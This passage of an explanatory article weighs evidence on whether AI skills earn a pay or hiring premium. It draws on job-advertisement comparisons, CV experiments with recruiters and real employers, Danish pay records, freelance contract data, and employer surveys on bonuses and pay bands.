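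Some of the 19.8% probably reflects differences between employers rather than the value of AI skills. NextChapter didn't match on location, and an employer in San Francisco may be more likely both to ask for AI skills and to pay well. Employers that ask for AI skills may also pay all their staff more. According to NextChapter, its matching probably removes most of the effect of large employers, but perhaps not all of it.

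Jobs within a function can also differ widely. The matched gap was 14.2% in finance and 14.8% in marketing, but 43.6% in data and analytics. In that field, an advertisement that lists AI skills may be for someone who builds machine-learning models, while one that doesn't may be for someone who compiles sales reports. Much of the 43.6% could therefore be pay for building AI systems.

Economists have also compared vacancies at the same firm, in the same detailed occupation, county and year. Advertised pay was about 9% higher with new skills in developing AI tools and about 4% higher with new skills in using them. On a salary of $64,000, 4% is about $2,600 rather than $18,000. Like Krueger's comparisons within occupations, this may understate the skill's value, because it leaves out raises people get by moving to a better-paying firm.

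### Applications that differ only in AI skills

Researchers can remove selection by inventing job applicants who differ only in their AI skills. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, ran such an experiment in August and September 2025 with 1,725 people who had hiring experience, mostly in the UK and the US. Each participant compared 10 to 15 pairs of made-up CVs and chose whom to invite for an interview, making 22,195 choices in total.

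Overall, listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being invited over an otherwise similar candidate who didn't list them by 8 to 15 percentage points, from the 50% expected if the skills made no difference. A certificate usually added little to claiming the skills. The effect was largest for software engineers, whose AI skills included building applications on top of language models. It was smaller for office assistants, who listed skills like automated reporting and prompt engineering for office tasks. Graphic designers who claimed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing, and 44% of the recruiters who assessed designers expressed negative views about AI skills.

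These recruiters had to choose one candidate from each pair, so if the candidate with AI skills wins 60% of the time, the other wins 40%. Once every applicant lists the skills, nobody gains an advantage from listing them. The experiment also measured invitations rather than pay.

AI skills may have helped partly because of what they implied about the applicant. Candidates aged about 60 without AI skills usually lost to candidates aged about 32, but older office assistants with certain AI certificates were chosen about half the time. Recruiters may have taken the certificate as a sign that the person was keeping up, much as employers once took an email address on a résumé. Recruiters who often used AI also favoured candidates with AI skills more strongly.

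An experiment with real vacancies was less encouraging. For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov sent 1,185 résumés to UK employers in 2021, randomly choosing which ones mentioned AI skills such as machine learning. About 9% of applicants with AI skills and 7% of those without got an interview, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points. In marketing the figures were 16% and 7%, but the experiment covered six fields, and one or two may stand out by chance.

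Firpo and colleagues also showed the résumés to 771 people with hiring experience, who expected the applicants with AI skills to get more interviews. Real employers showed no clear preference for those applicants. This difference is a reason for caution about the 2025 experiment, where recruiters' choices also had no consequences for them. But the real vacancies date from before ChatGPT, and employers may well value AI skills more now.

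The economist Nick Drydakis found a much larger effect, also with real employers. He sent applications from economics students to more than 1,300 British firms, and some of the applications mentioned a university module called "AI in Business". IZA, a labour economics institute, reports that the module raised the chance of an interview by 22.7 percentage points. According to Higher Ed Dive, applicants with the module were also invited to interview for jobs that paid more, on average 12% more for men and 13% more for women.

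That doesn't mean any firm offered an applicant more money because of the module. Large firms were especially keen on it, and they tend to pay more. If they invited many more applicants with the module and small firms didn't, average pay among the invitations would rise even though every job paid the same as before. Getting into a better-paying firm still benefits the applicant. However, a university module involves much more than an afternoon of learning to write prompts.

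### Pay records and freelance contracts

Unlike job advertisements and interview invitations, employment records show what people earned. In 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records covering 7,000 workplaces to study the effects of AI chatbots. They found modest gains in productivity but almost no increase in pay or reduction in working hours, according to Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns*.

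Even a real effect on pay could be too small to detect. If a chatbot made a worker 3% more productive and a fifth of the gain went into wages, pay would rise by 0.6%, or about $380 on a salary of $64,000. A fifth is the share that went into wages when broadband made Norwegian graduates more productive.

The Danish result is the best evidence here against a large, general pay premium for using AI, but it concerns whether people used chatbots, not how well they used them. A few excellent users could have received substantial raises while average pay hardly changed. The chatbots were also much weaker than those of late 2026, and employers had little time to change jobs or salaries.

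Freelance pay could adjust faster, because clients and workers agree a new price for each contract. UX Tigers, a website about software design, describes UCLA research on 2.26 million freelance contracts. In the occupations most exposed to AI, clients gave less attention to freelancers' skills, credentials and reputations. This may be because AI narrows the gap between freelancers, leaving clients less reason to pay extra for a better one. But Stephany and colleagues cite research in which demand on freelance platforms shifted towards skills that complement AI after ChatGPT's release. Both could be true if clients pay less for work AI can do and more for the skills that make its output useful.

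People can also gain from AI when nobody is paying for AI skill. When Freelancer.com introduced a tool that wrote cover letters, access to it raised workers' chances of hearing back from a client by 5.2%, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). The tool wrote the letter, so using it took little skill. If most applicants use such a tool, clients also learn less about an applicant from a polished letter.

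### What became of the prompt engineer

Prompt engineering came closest to making skill with AI tools an occupation in its own right. Job seekers' interest in the title faded early, but employers' interest in the skill continued under other titles. Lightcast counted US advertisements that asked for generative AI skills, a category that includes prompt engineering:

| Type of job | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
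| Generative AI engineers | 1,620 | 11,160 |
| Other computing jobs | 1,120 | 39,230 |
| Jobs outside computing | 3,220 | 29,045 |

The number of generative AI engineers grew about sevenfold, but their share of these advertisements fell from 27% to 14%. These engineers are mostly builders, as their job title suggests, so their growth doesn't mean employers wanted more people whose whole job was writing prompts. Prompting seems to have become one of the skills listed for other jobs.

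Most employers didn't ask for skill with AI. In 2024, about 0.6% of advertisements for clerical jobs and 1.3% of those for finance jobs mentioned any AI skill. In NextChapter's data from December 2026, the figures were 8% for administrative jobs and 12% for finance jobs. The 2024 figures come from another company that collects advertisements differently, so we can't calculate a growth rate, but the requirement has probably become much more common.

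### Bonuses, pay bands and unpaid requirements

In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, which Burleigh reported in October 2026, 72% of managers planned to raise pay for recruits with relevant AI skills. Those plans don't cover people already in the job. In a Randstad survey, more than 63% of employees said their pay still depended strictly on their job title and its pay band, the fixed range of salaries for that job. Crofoot told Human Resources Director that many organisations hesitate to factor any kind of skill into pay.

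Some employers reward AI skills through bonuses instead. Randstad reports that base salaries in the US digital sector are growing by only 2.5 to 3.8%, while employers direct bonuses towards specialists in areas such as AI automation and data pipelines. Bonuses are a sensible way to pay for a skill that may not last, because an employer can stop them if a new model makes the skill unnecessary, while a raise normally continues every year. Advertised salaries therefore leave out some of what employers pay for AI skills. But these bonuses again go mainly to specialists, and an accountant who is good with a chatbot may never get one.

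Employers may be coming to expect ordinary users to have skill with AI without paying more for it. Hale reported that employers already expect everyone to know the basics. An employer can add AI to a job description without raising the pay band, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Job advertisements would miss many cases because, according to Lightcast, millions of people use AI in jobs whose descriptions didn't mention it when they were hired.

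Workers may get training instead of higher pay. Crofoot says that employers who can't afford to hire people with AI skills train the staff they have. Job seekers seem to value training. According to Randstad, 49% of technology candidates in the US and Canada turn down offers that don't include paid certifications or continuing training. But training also increases the supply of skilled workers, which tends to lower any pay premium for the skill.
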